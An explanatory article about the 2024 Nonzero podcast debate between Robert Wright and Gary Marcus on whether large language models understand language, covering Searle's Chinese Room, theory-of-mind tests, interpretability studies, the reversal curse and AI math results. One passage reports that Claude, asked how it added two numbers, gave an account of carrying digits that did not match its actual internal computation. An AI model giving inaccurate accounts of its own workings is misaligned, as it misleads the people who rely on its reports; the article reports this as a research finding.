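# Robert Wright and Gary Marcus on the Limits of Language Models and AI Regulation (Nonzero Podcast, 2024)

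## Which conversation was this, and who was speaking?

*Does AI Understand Things?* (2024) is an hour-long episode of the podcast Nonzero, in which the host, the American journalist Robert Wright, argues with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Wright thinks these programs have some real understanding of language, but Marcus disagrees. They also discuss whether anyone can or should slow down the development of AI.

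Many experts were having the same argument at the time. In *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) surveyed what they called a heated debate among AI researchers over whether LLMs understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in anything like the way people do.

### Dating the episode

Wright and Marcus recorded the conversation on 13 February 2024, nine months after Marcus testified about AI to a US Senate subcommittee. It runs for 60 minutes and 5 seconds. Wright released it to the public on 22 February, but some people heard it sooner. In the episode's comment thread at the NonZero Newsletter (2024), one listener recommends another podcast, dated 19 February, as out "just this morning".

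No Wright and Marcus episode can be found from 2023, the year of the Senate hearing. NonZero Newsletter's *Sitemap* for 2023, the newsletter's own index of that year's posts and episodes, has no title with Marcus's name in it. There is also no second Marcus episode in Nonzero's listings for the two months after this one or for autumn 2025, or among the NonZero Newsletter's posts for November 2026. These later lists cover only part of the time since, so they don't rule out another episode, although searches for the two names together lead only to this one.

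### Robert Wright

Wright writes about evolution, religion and the direction of history. His books include *The Evolution of God*, *Why Buddhism Is True* and *Nonzero*, which gave the podcast its name and argues that history tends to reward cooperation that benefits both sides. In 2005 he co-founded Bloggingheads.tv, a website where pairs of people argued on video. Marcus had been a guest there when his book *Kluge* was new, but with a different interviewer, according to National Geographic's *the haphazard mind*.

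Wright was interested in AI well before ChatGPT. In 2010 he recorded a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. He reran it in 2023, the same year he published essays with titles like "OK, it's time to freak out about AI" and "ChatGPT is capable of cognitive empathy!" When he spoke to Marcus he was already working on a book about AI, which came out in 2026 as *The God Test*. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed him about it, summed up its argument as, among other things, that almost nobody takes AI seriously enough and that today's models genuinely understand, so Wright's view had not changed after two more years of debate. By then he also had a personal reason to be impressed by AI. He told Fortune (2026) that it had helped him make sense of an ambiguous MRI report on his own cancer.

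Wright had discussed AI with several guests before Marcus came on. According to the podcast's listings, his 2023 guests included the psychologist Michal Kosinski (April), the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee (May, and twice more that year), Timothy Nguyen of Google (July), and two people who worry about AI catastrophe, Connor Leahy (July) and Dan Hendrycks (November). In *How Does AI Work?* (Wright, 2023), Nguyen explained why he considers chatbots more than "stochastic parrots", a critics' phrase for programs that string words together by probability without grasping their meaning. Unlike Marcus, none of these five was known for doubting that neural networks are the right approach to AI.

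### Gary Marcus

Marcus came to AI from the study of the mind. Carroll, in *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense*, introduces him as a cognitive scientist with a doctorate from MIT. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), Marcus called understanding the mind his "first true love". He is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. His early research dealt with how children learn language, including why they say "breaked" when no adult around them does. One explanation is that the child has learned the rule "add -ed to any verb", and another is that the child is extending a pattern from similar-sounding verbs. Much of the later argument about AI is a version of the dispute between these two explanations.

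He also founded and ran Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought, and then the robotics company Robust.AI. His books include *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), on whether neural networks can account for human thought, and *Rebooting AI*, written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

Marcus is known mainly for criticizing deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. GBH's *Gary Marcus* credits him with anticipating many of the limits of current AI "decades in advance", but it is a publicity profile, and judging his predictions would take better evidence. He has been a critic for a long time, as the profile says, and he continues to be one. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, he and the physicist Brian Greene discuss why, according to the festival, the field is quietly giving up the idea that making models bigger will be enough.

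As Carroll notes, Marcus wants to keep neural networks and combine them with symbolic AI, an older approach. Readers need to know how the two differ to follow his side of the conversation.

### How a large language model works

An LLM is a neural network, which in practice means a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. Text goes in as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Out comes a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. After "the cat sat on the", the word "mat" might get 0.3, "floor" 0.1, and "parliament" almost nothing. The program picks a token in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again. A chatbot's reply is this step repeated a few hundred times.

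The weights start out random, so at first the probabilities are useless. Training fixes that:

1. Developers feed the network a stretch of real text, and the network assigns probabilities to the next token.
2. The training program checks what probability, *p*, the network gave to the token that really came next, and computes an error, usually −ln *p*. If *p* was 0.01 the error is about 4.6. If *p* was 0.5 it is about 0.7, and if *p* was 1 it is zero.
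3. The training program works out, for each weight, which direction of change would make the error smaller, and moves the weight slightly that way.
4. It does this again, over a large part of the text on the internet.

The same method works for other kinds of data. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) gives the example of a network for spotting tumours in images, where developers adjust the weights until the answers are right. Wright describes the process similarly for language in *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, the NonZero Newsletter essay he published alongside the episode. He says the network changes its connections each time it gets an answer wrong, which simplifies a little. The weights also change after right answers, because the right token's probability was almost never exactly 1.

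Nearly every LLM of the time used a design called the transformer, which dates from 2017. Its main mechanism calculates which other words in a passage are relevant to each word, so the model treats "bank" differently next to "river" than next to "loan". Chatbots also go through further training, in which people rate answers and developers adjust the model's weights towards the answers people prefer.

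The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Vectors matter more for this conversation than the rest of the machinery. Wright explains them with a toy map that has two dimensions, how deadly an animal is and how fast it is. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). The rattlesnake is therefore about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger, which seems about right for those two qualities. A real model has thousands of unlabeled dimensions. The values come from the training described above, and words with similar meanings tend to end up close together.

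Wright calls this map "semantic space". He and Marcus could both accept everything in the last few paragraphs and still disagree about whether having such a map counts as knowing what words mean.

### How symbolic AI differs

In symbolic AI, by contrast, programmers write knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules, which the computer then applies. Suppose a program contains the rule "if X is the mother of Y, and Y is male, then Y is X's son", together with the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is male. It can then identify both Ben's mother and Ann's son. The rule works for any X and Y, including people whose names are new to the program. Similarly, the school method of adding numbers by carrying digits works for forty-digit numbers as well as two-digit ones.

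An LLM has no such rule that a programmer could read. Whatever it has learned about mothers and sons came from examples and is spread across its weights. People have to test it to find out whether it will handle a case unlike those examples.

Symbolic AI also has a serious weakness, because somebody has to write the rules. People can do that for arithmetic or family trees, but nobody has managed it for recognising a face or following small talk, which neural networks turned out to be good at. In 1980 the symbolic approach dominated the field, while neural networks were what Wright calls in his essay "a fringe enterprise", with a few champions such as Geoffrey Hinton. By 2024 the positions had reversed. Marcus has been asking for a system that joins the two, which is called hybrid or neurosymbolic.

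### The hour, chapter by chapter

Wright's show notes divide the conversation into nine chapters. Some podcast apps show start times about half a minute later than these.

| Start | Chapter title | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Gary's background and place in the AI world | 1:17 |
| 1:17 | Are Gary's views on AI paradoxical? | 7:31 |
| 8:48 | Bob: Searle's Chinese Room argument is dead | 10:13 |
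| 19:01 | Have LLMs demonstrated "theory of mind"? | 7:05 |
| 26:06 | Arguing the semantics of an LLM's "semantic space" | 5:30 |
| 31:36 | Do LLM representations map onto the real world? | 9:16 |
| 40:52 | Can (and should) we slow down AI development? | 10:51 |
| 51:43 | Gary: I've never seen a field as myopic as AI today | 2:42 |
| 54:25 | The (symbolic?) future of AI | 5:40 |

The four chapters from 8:48 to 40:52, a bit more than half the hour, are all about understanding. They begin with the Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which the philosopher John Searle imagines answering questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know, by following written rules. Searle argued that following rules for symbols is not understanding. The conversation then moves to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel, and then to the map of words and whether anything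 connects it to the outside world.

The chapter on slowing AI down runs just under eleven minutes. It is the only chapter whose title refers to policy, and no title mentions particular risks, near-term or catastrophic. Wright and Marcus may have discussed some of this earlier, under the "paradoxical" heading. The paradox is presumably that Marcus thinks these systems are much weaker than their makers claim but still wants governments to regulate them firmly.

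The titles indicate the topics but little else. For example, "Searle's Chinese Room argument is dead" is Wright's opinion, and it doesn't indicate how Marcus answered.

### What record survives

The audio is still online. The podcast app Metacast advertises transcripts for its users, but the only text on the open web seems to be a short passage of Marcus speaking, quoted in New Savanna's *Does AI Understand Things?* (2024), a blog post from the day after the release. At about 53:34, Marcus complains that transformers take nearly all the money and the students, and predicts that by 2030 people will regret it. He calls the field "intellectually narrow" there, while the chapter title uses "myopic". He may have used both words within a couple of minutes, or the title may be a paraphrase, so it is safer not to quote the chapter titles as speech.

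The listener comments fill in some of the rest, but they vary in reliability. Two listeners separately mention Marcus's example of a self-driving car that ran into an aircraft, so he almost certainly used it. Another lists examples including a question about Tom Cruise's mother and an invented pet chicken, but describes them as the Marcus examples "I've seen so far", and some could easily come from his articles. Several commenters were continuing a quarrel with Wright from the year before, and they tended to hear Marcus as agreeing with them.

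Wright's own replies in that thread are better evidence. He writes that he had stressed the semantic map in the conversation, and he was annoyed that a critic had left it out. He also says that he is agnostic about whether LLMs have any subjective experience and never claimed they do. One of the critics urged him to have on the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots". He eventually did, and the Chinese Room and the question of understanding come up again in Wright's *The Case Against AI*.

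The longest document is Wright's companion essay, which sets out his full case against Searle. Marcus published no companion essay, so his side of the conversation has to come from the recording, the one transcribed passage and what listeners remembered. His other writing can help check what he probably meant.

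## Do language models understand what they say?

In his companion essay, Wright makes the strong claim that large language models have refuted Searle's argument, the best-known one against machine understanding. Whether they have depends on what Searle argued, and his argument covers more than the one-line version suggests.

### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) focused on programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who are asked whether he ate the hamburger know that he didn't, even though this is never stated. Schank's programs could print the right answer to questions like this, and some AI supporters concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

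In the thought experiment, Searle does the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room, where people hand him three batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching symbols by shape alone. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand either.

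In Searle's words, such programs have "only a syntax but no semantics". Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the general version, from 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.
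4. So a program by itself is not enough to produce a mind.

The Chinese room is supposed to establish step 3. Searle denied only that running the right program is enough for a machine to think. He called brains machines, and he allowed that some other physical material might do what brains do.

The most common objection is that the man is just one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Some philosophers responded that such a man would have two minds, one of which knows Chinese. Wright instead disputes the claim that a program has no semantics.

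### Wright's argument

Wright begins by defining understanding. By his definition, given in his NonZero Newsletter essay, a system understands if it uses information-processing structures that do the same job as the ones critical to understanding in a human brain. This leaves out what understanding feels like. Nobody can check from outside whether an AI feels anything, so Wright thinks a definition that requires feeling makes the debate pointless. He adds that Searle's 1980 paper never mentions consciousness, though Searle later described it as an argument about consciousness. A late draft does use the word once, in passing, but Wright is right that the argument doesn't depend on it.

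His next step is semantic space. On his toy map of animals, the distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in lethality and speed:

- Rattlesnake (8, 3) to tiger (10, 10): √(2² + 7²) = √53, or about 7.3
- Rattlesnake (8, 3) to scorpion (5, 2): √(3² + 1²) = √10, or about 3.2
- Tiger (10, 10) to scorpion (5, 2): √(5² + 8²) = √89, or about 9.4

If someone asks you what a tiger is, you might list traits such as stripes, four legs and speed. Wright argues that a long enough row of numbers can hold the same list. Similar things also have similar rows of numbers, whereas the shapes of Searle's Chinese characters don't show which things are similar.

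But the distances depend on the scale. If someone multiplies every lethality score by ten, the rattlesnake is 21.2 units from the tiger and 30.0 from the scorpion, so its nearest neighbor becomes the tiger instead of the scorpion. Wright chose a sensible scale because he already knew about animals. A real model gets its scale from training on text, which makes the real case more impressive than the toy example. The numbers alone also don't make the example about animals, since the distances stay the same if someone renames the axes "price" and "weight" and the three points "lamp", "sofa" and "stool".

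Wright expects this complaint, which concerns intentionality, the philosophical term for being about something. Searle held that a computer's symbols are about things only in the minds of the people who program and use it. Wright doesn't know whether a position on the map is enough to make the word "apple" about apples ("Beats me!"), but he points to models that can process images. If someone points a phone at an apple, such a model will name it, explain that it's a fruit and suggest desserts. Wright says this connects the word to the thing, so these models have intentionality even on a strict view, and he concludes that Searle's argument is dead.

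Searle had already discussed cameras in 1980. He imagined the room inside a robot, with some of the Chinese symbols coming from a television camera and some of the symbols the man hands out moving the robot's legs. The man knows none of this and is still just matching symbols. Wright's essay doesn't address this passage, which is a serious gap because the essay declares the argument dead. A model does receive an image as a long series of numbers, much as Searle described.

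The semantic map isn't entirely new to the argument either. Searle noted that Schank's programs had a "representation" of what people know about restaurants, and he said his argument applied to any formal program. Given a few million years, the man in the room could do a transformer's arithmetic by hand without learning any Chinese.

None of this makes Searle right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a little man shuffling paper is the wrong kind of link between a camera and a symbol, and that a different link could still be the right kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think meaning comes from causal connections. In one family of theories, a state inside a system means "kiwi" because of its links to other states, such as those for "bird" and "flightless", while in another it means "kiwi" because it is connected in the right way to actual kiwis.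 Wright's map fits the first family and his camera fits the second, so anyone who accepts either has a reason to grant LLMs some semantics. Searle accepted neither, so Wright's argument is worthwhile but doesn't refute him.

In 2026 Wright put more emphasis on how the map develops. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI that goes far beyond* that Wright had assumed in 1983 that engineers would need to implant the connection between words and meanings. Instead, networks developed a way to represent meaning because it helped them predict text. In an interview for *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Wright (2026) discussed a parallel from vision, where networks that learn to recognize images develop edge detectors, as the brain did through natural selection. This parallel is good support for "does the same job", but Wright also said in the interview that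 nobody yet knows how the brain represents the meaning of words, so the brain's side of the comparison is missing for language.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus thinks language models do not understand what they say. In a conversation with the chess grandmaster Garry Kasparov, quoted by The Decoder, he called the belief that they do "one of the most profound illusions of our time".

At its strongest, Marcus's argument is roughly that people know things about the world and write some of them down, and a model learns how the written words go together. The model therefore has a map of what people write. Where people have written a lot, and accurately, that map will agree with the world. A system that keeps track of the world and one that only keeps track of text will then give the same answers, so you can't tell which one you have from its right answers, however many it gives. Marcus uses chess as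 an example. A chatbot can recite the rules because they appear all over its training text, but he says it has no internal model of the board when it plays.

This sounds like Searle's Chinese Room argument, and some readers have taken it that way. *Google's AI is not sentient. Not even slightly*, Marcus's 2022 article on the chatbot LaMDA, called the program "a spreadsheet for words". *Verbal parity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the article as an allusion to the Chinese Room but notes that some readers disagree.

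Searle imagines a room that gives perfect answers and still understands nothing, whereas Marcus argues from the wrong answers that models give. If models stopped making mistakes, Marcus would lose most of his evidence, but Searle's argument would be just as strong. Marcus also wants AI to make more use of explicit symbols and rules, which is how Schank's programs, Searle's original target, worked. If Searle is right, the machines Marcus prefers wouldn't understand anything either. Marcus would therefore be unwise to rely on Searle, and he doesn't need to, because he denies understanding to these models, not to every possible machine. In the one transcribed part of his talk with Wright, he complains that the field has committed itself entirely to one design.

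*Verbal parity* also gives a good answer to the "map of text" argument. Words appear together largely because the things they describe go together in the world. Even in fiction, people rarely walk on the ceiling. A good enough model of text is therefore indirectly a model of the world, though false statements complicate this. This answer shows that text contains information about the world, but not how much of it a given model has learned.

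### Theory of mind

Wright's favorite evidence is a test he ran on GPT-4. He described an elaborate situation involving a student and a professor and asked what the student would feel at the end. According to Lichtenberg, the model answered in one word, "schadenfreude", and Wright concluded that it could put itself in another person's position.

Listeners in the episode's comment thread at Nonzero (2024) report that Marcus replied that the model's answer could be just another statistical correlation. One of them adds that when someone suffers a public embarrassment, somebody in the audience usually enjoys it. Another listener remembers the model listing schadenfreude as only one possibility, which would be a weaker result. In either case, a single prompt can't settle much, because although Wright's story was new, stories of that type are common.

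Psychologists have a better method, the false-belief task. For example, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has read the label but has never looked inside. What does she think is in the bag? To answer "chocolate", you have to distinguish what Sam believes from what you know.

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave 40 tasks of this kind to a series of models in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). In the spring 2023 version, GPT-3.5 solved about 90% and GPT-4 about 95%. Wright and Kosinski discussed the experiments each had run in *How Human is AI?* (Wright, 2023), ten months before the Marcus episode.

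In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman then changed small details of the task. In one version the bag is transparent. In others, Sam can't read, a friend she trusts has told her what's inside, or she filled the bag herself. Anyone who understands the original task can see that the label no longer matters, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam expected chocolate. Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score.

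Kosinski made his test much harder in the version published in a journal in 2024. Each of the 40 tasks had eight forms: the false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve a task. Someone tossing a coin for each form would manage that once in 256 tries. GPT-3.5, which had solved about 90% of the earlier tasks, solved 20%. GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of a six-year-old.

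Marcus's account predicts GPT-3.5's collapse. GPT-4's result is harder for him to explain, because Kosinski's team wrote the stories for the study and the controls lower the score of a model that merely recognizes the type of puzzle.

Later tests found a different weakness. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Gu and colleagues used very short stories, such as one about a shopper who carries a can of chips to the checkout when the chips inside are moldy. GPT-4o was right more than 95% of the time about whether the person in the story knew the hidden fact. It was right only about half the time about what the person would do next, and about 15% of the time when judging whether the person's behavior was reasonable. Paying for the chips is reasonable, for example, because the shopper can't see the mold. OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem in writing before answering, did much better on the last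 two questions but still made many mistakes.

These models are old by now, but higher scores on the same tests wouldn't end the argument. As Hu, Sosa and Ullman explain in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025), this is because researchers haven't agreed whether a model with theory of mind must only behave as people do or must also use similar computations. Wright's definition requires similar computations, so checking whether a model meets it means examining the model's internal workings.

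### What researchers find inside

The usual tool is a probe, a small program that tests whether a fact can be worked out from a model's internal numbers. If a simple probe can work out the position of each piece on a game board from those numbers, they contain that information.

Studies of board games are relevant to Marcus's chess example. *Verbal parity* cites a 2021 study in which GPT-2, trained on chess games written out as moves, kept track of where the pieces were. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could recover the state of the board from the model's internal numbers, though the model had never been shown a board. When the researchers altered those numbers to stand for a different board, the model's next moves became legal for that board, so the model was using its representation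 of the board to predict moves.

That was a small model trained on a single game. Gurnee and Tegmark studied Llama 2, which was trained on ordinary text, and showed in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) that probes could read approximate latitudes and longitudes from the model as it processed place names. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

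Marcus can't dismiss this as a spreadsheet for words. A flat claim that language models have no internal models of anything is now false.

Some evidence still supports a more careful claim, that a system can give excellent answers from a bad model of the world, as Marcus warned. Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained a transformer on turn-by-turn taxi routes in New York. Its directions were almost always valid, so they didn't reveal that its map was wrong. When the researchers reconstructed the street map its answers implied, they found streets that don't exist, some crossing over others at impossible angles. Closing 1% of the streets cut its accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

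The Anthropic study has an example that suits Marcus too. To add 36 and 59, Claude used two parallel routes, one for the rough size of the answer and another for the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as a schoolbook would. The sum was right, but the explanation apparently came from text about arithmetic. (People are often wrong about how they do things as well, so this doesn't separate models from us as neatly as it might seem.)

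### How much depends on the definition?

Much of the disagreement among Wright's listeners, and some of the disagreement with Marcus, comes from people using "understand" to mean different things.

| What "understanding" means | Who uses it this way | What could settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Having the experience of understanding | Several listeners | Nothing available now |
| Having symbols that mean something to the system itself, because of causal powers like a brain's | Searle | No behavior, and no fact about the program |
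| Processing information in a way that does the same job as in a brain | Wright | Comparing the insides of models and brains |
| Answering correctly in unfamiliar cases | One listener, and in practice often Marcus | Tests |

More capable models don't change the answer in the first two rows. Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees, and said he understood German less well than French, but he held that a computer understands nothing at all. Wright can reject that view, but he can't disprove it by pointing to a better chatbot.

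In the comments under his NonZero Newsletter essay, Wright made a useful argument about the last two rows. A listener proposed defining understanding purely by behavior, as the ability to predict what happens in a new situation. Wright declined, pointing out that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun agree about what LLMs can do but disagree about whether the models understand, so "understanding" must refer to something besides performance.

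The same listener asked a fair question about Wright's definition: how do you measure whether two structures are "functionally comparable"? Wright answered that the brain and an LLM share the function of turning symbols into some representation of meaning. This standard is so general that Schank's restaurant program might meet it. Another listener objected that "semantic space" is only a label for statistical patterns. The Othello and Dallas experiments are a better answer to that objection than any Wright gave, because they show internal states that stand for particular things, and altering those states changes the output.

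Searle also objected to definitions like Wright's. If "information processing" already includes meaning, saying that computers do it assumes the answer. If it doesn't, stomachs and thermostats process information too. Wright's best reply is probably that nothing in a stomach relates words to one another, but that reply works only if he says more exactly what relating them involves.

Evidence can decide the remaining part of the dispute, which is how accurate a model's internal picture of the world is and whether that picture holds up in cases unlike the training data. As a listener remarked in the Nonzero thread, almost every sentence typed into a chatbot is new, so "outside the training data" is a matter of degree. It would help to know how much a case can differ from the training data before a model fails.

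## Have the limits that Marcus described lasted?

Marcus claims that language models do well on cases close to their training data and fail on cases far enough from it, though he thinks a case doesn't have to differ very much for them to fail. He also claims that making the same design bigger will not fix this. If developers eliminated the failures by adding something other than size, he would be wrong that the failures would last but could still be right that size alone would not fix them.

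### Why he expects networks to fail

In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann from about the end of 2024, Marcus described an experiment he published in 1998. He had trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could copy even numbers they hadn't seen but failed on odd ones.

Even numbers in binary always end in 0. For example, 6 is 0110 and 10 is 1010. The correct last digit was 0 in every example, so a network could learn to output 0 there whatever the input. Given 7, which is 0111, such a network returns 0110, or 6. A person who saw the same examples would guess that the rule was "copy the number", but the network learned another rule that fitted them equally well.

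Marcus concluded that networks are good at interpolation (handling cases that lie among their examples) and bad at extrapolation (going beyond them). He says an LLM approximates how people use language without learning the abstract rules behind it.

The experiment is clear, but a network with one hidden layer is very different from a model trained on much of the internet. It is also hard to say what that much text doesn't cover. If Marcus counts a case as "close to the training data" whenever a model gets it right, no result could prove him wrong. He needs examples that someone can identify as unfamiliar before testing a model on them.

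Marcus proposes hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs. For example, a network could read the digits in a photograph and a symbolic program could add them. He compares LLMs to the fast, automatic thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, and symbolic AI to the slower, deliberate System 2. A listener remembers him bringing up System 1 with Wright. Marcus told Hoffmann that hybrid AI would not be enough on its own.

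Other researchers disagree with Marcus. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, as saying that adding a hand-made symbolic part "is probably a mistake". Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods with more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches incompatible with the way networks learn. One difficulty is that training changes weights in small steps, which isn't possible for a rule that either applies or doesn't.

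### Tom Cruise's mother

In the episode, besides the Tesla that hit a jet, Marcus probably gave the example of the room with no elephants, since a listener complained right afterward that he had said language models struggle with negation. Tom Cruise's mother, the invented facts and the long sums appear in only one listener's list. Marcus had already written about at least two of these examples. His newsletter's 2023 index includes an essay on why "math is hard" for LLMs and another on an "elegant and powerful new result" against them, presumably the one about Tom Cruise.

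That result comes from Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. It named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for instance. They then gave it the parent from each of the 1,573 pairs it had got right and asked for the child. GPT-4 succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success.

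This didn't prove much by itself, since the researchers couldn't see GPT-4's training data and the model might have been withholding personal information. So they invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. They wrote each one in 30 different ways, always with the name and description in the same order, and trained GPT-3 on them.

| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
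|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Paraphrases, a larger dataset and extra facts written in both orders didn't help. GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so there was no sign that it had stored the fact in that direction. This doesn't support the view of the listener who listed the examples, who thought the failure was like a person knowing a name but being unable to recall it.

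The same models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so they can make the inference. But training on a sentence that states the fact in one direction doesn't teach them to recall it in the other. A symbolic program with the mother-and-son rule would get both answers from one entry.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves why this happens in a simplified model. You can picture the model's memory as a grid of numbers, with one block for links from A to B and another for links from B to A. Training on "A's mother is B" fills the A-to-B block but leaves the B-to-A block at zero, so when someone asks who B's child is, the right answer scores no higher than a wrong one.

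Researchers have found ways around the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. They also explained that more text doesn't solve the problem because most facts are rare, so even a huge collection will contain many of them in only one order. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies a different kind of model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage and is less prone to the problem.

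In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside models that had overcome the reversal curse and found little evidence that the models stored each fact once. The models seemed to store the two directions separately, as if they were different facts, which might lend Marcus some support.

This limit has lasted better than most of his examples, though it matters less to users of a chatbot that can look things up. The Tom Cruise question is now a poor test, because so many people have written about it that the answer must appear often in the training data in both orders.

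### Invented facts

The listener's list also includes false stories about Marcus's pet chicken and a car crash involving Elon Musk. Next-word prediction does not distinguish a remembered fact from a plausible guess. The listener objected that people bluff too, and that nobody had told the model to be truthful.

In his interview with Hoffmann, Marcus said that telling an LLM not to hallucinate doesn't work reliably, and that these systems can't do basic fact-checking.

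According to Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, Marcus predicts that "pure" LLMs will still hallucinate in 2029, though other designs may do better. The prediction will probably come true, but a single false statement would be enough to fulfill it. A forecast of how often models will invent facts, and on what kinds of question, would better test whether the problem is shrinking.

### From long sums to open problems

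In 2023 chatbots often got long sums wrong even though they could recite the method. A model writes an answer from left to right, but the first digit can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, for example, a carry runs through the whole number. A person with pencil and paper works from the right, but the model had to get the carry right before it had written anything down.

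This had largely stopped being a practical problem by the time of the episode. The same listener noted that the newest GPT could write and run a program, and quoted its correct sum of two ten-digit numbers. Marcus could fairly answer that the program did the adding rather than the model.

Marcus gives a newer example in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. He recalls a 2025 study by Apple researchers that tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. The models managed a few disks but failed with more. The rule is the same for any number of disks, but the shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. Failing on the longer version suggests that a model hasn't reliably applied the rule, though a person writing out 1,023 moves would probably make a mistake too.

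Then AI began to solve problems that no mathematician had solved. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an almost 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus (2026) called this "clearly impressive" but told his readers to check the fine print.

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's papers completely solve 63% of the problems and solve special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs, and fourteen others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

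Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the results as "Fields Medal level", after one of the highest honors in mathematics. Most of the 372 results are general proofs, and only 78 are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching through many cases.

These proofs weren't in any model's training data, because nobody had found them before. Marcus could say that they combine known methods, but so do most human proofs. An unqualified claim that language models fail outside their training data is therefore false.

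Marcus (2026) replied to the October release the next day, in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*. He said it might be a real step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth of human ability. He said it might instead be a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, with "no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had described neither the system's design nor its training.

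These are reasonable questions, and Leech and colleagues also note that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts. But Marcus has moved from saying that models break down on unfamiliar cases to asking whether they succeed only where a computer can check the answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, has lost patience with sceptics who respond to each achievement by naming something AI hasn't done yet. He doesn't name Marcus in that complaint, and Marcus's question is better than most such objections. It still needs an answer for law, medicine and everyday advice, where a proof checker can't verify what a model says.

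### A room with no elephants

Marcus published this example in *There Must be Some Misunderstanding*, apparently a few days before he spoke to Wright. People had asked a chatbot for pictures of a room with no elephants, and the pictures they got had elephants in them. He wrote that scale alone would not fix the trouble with negation.

The elephant example was never good evidence about language models. As two listeners pointed out, the chatbot could write a limerick without elephants, and the error came from the separate program that drew the picture. Image generators learn from pictures with captions, and captions rarely mention what isn't in the picture.

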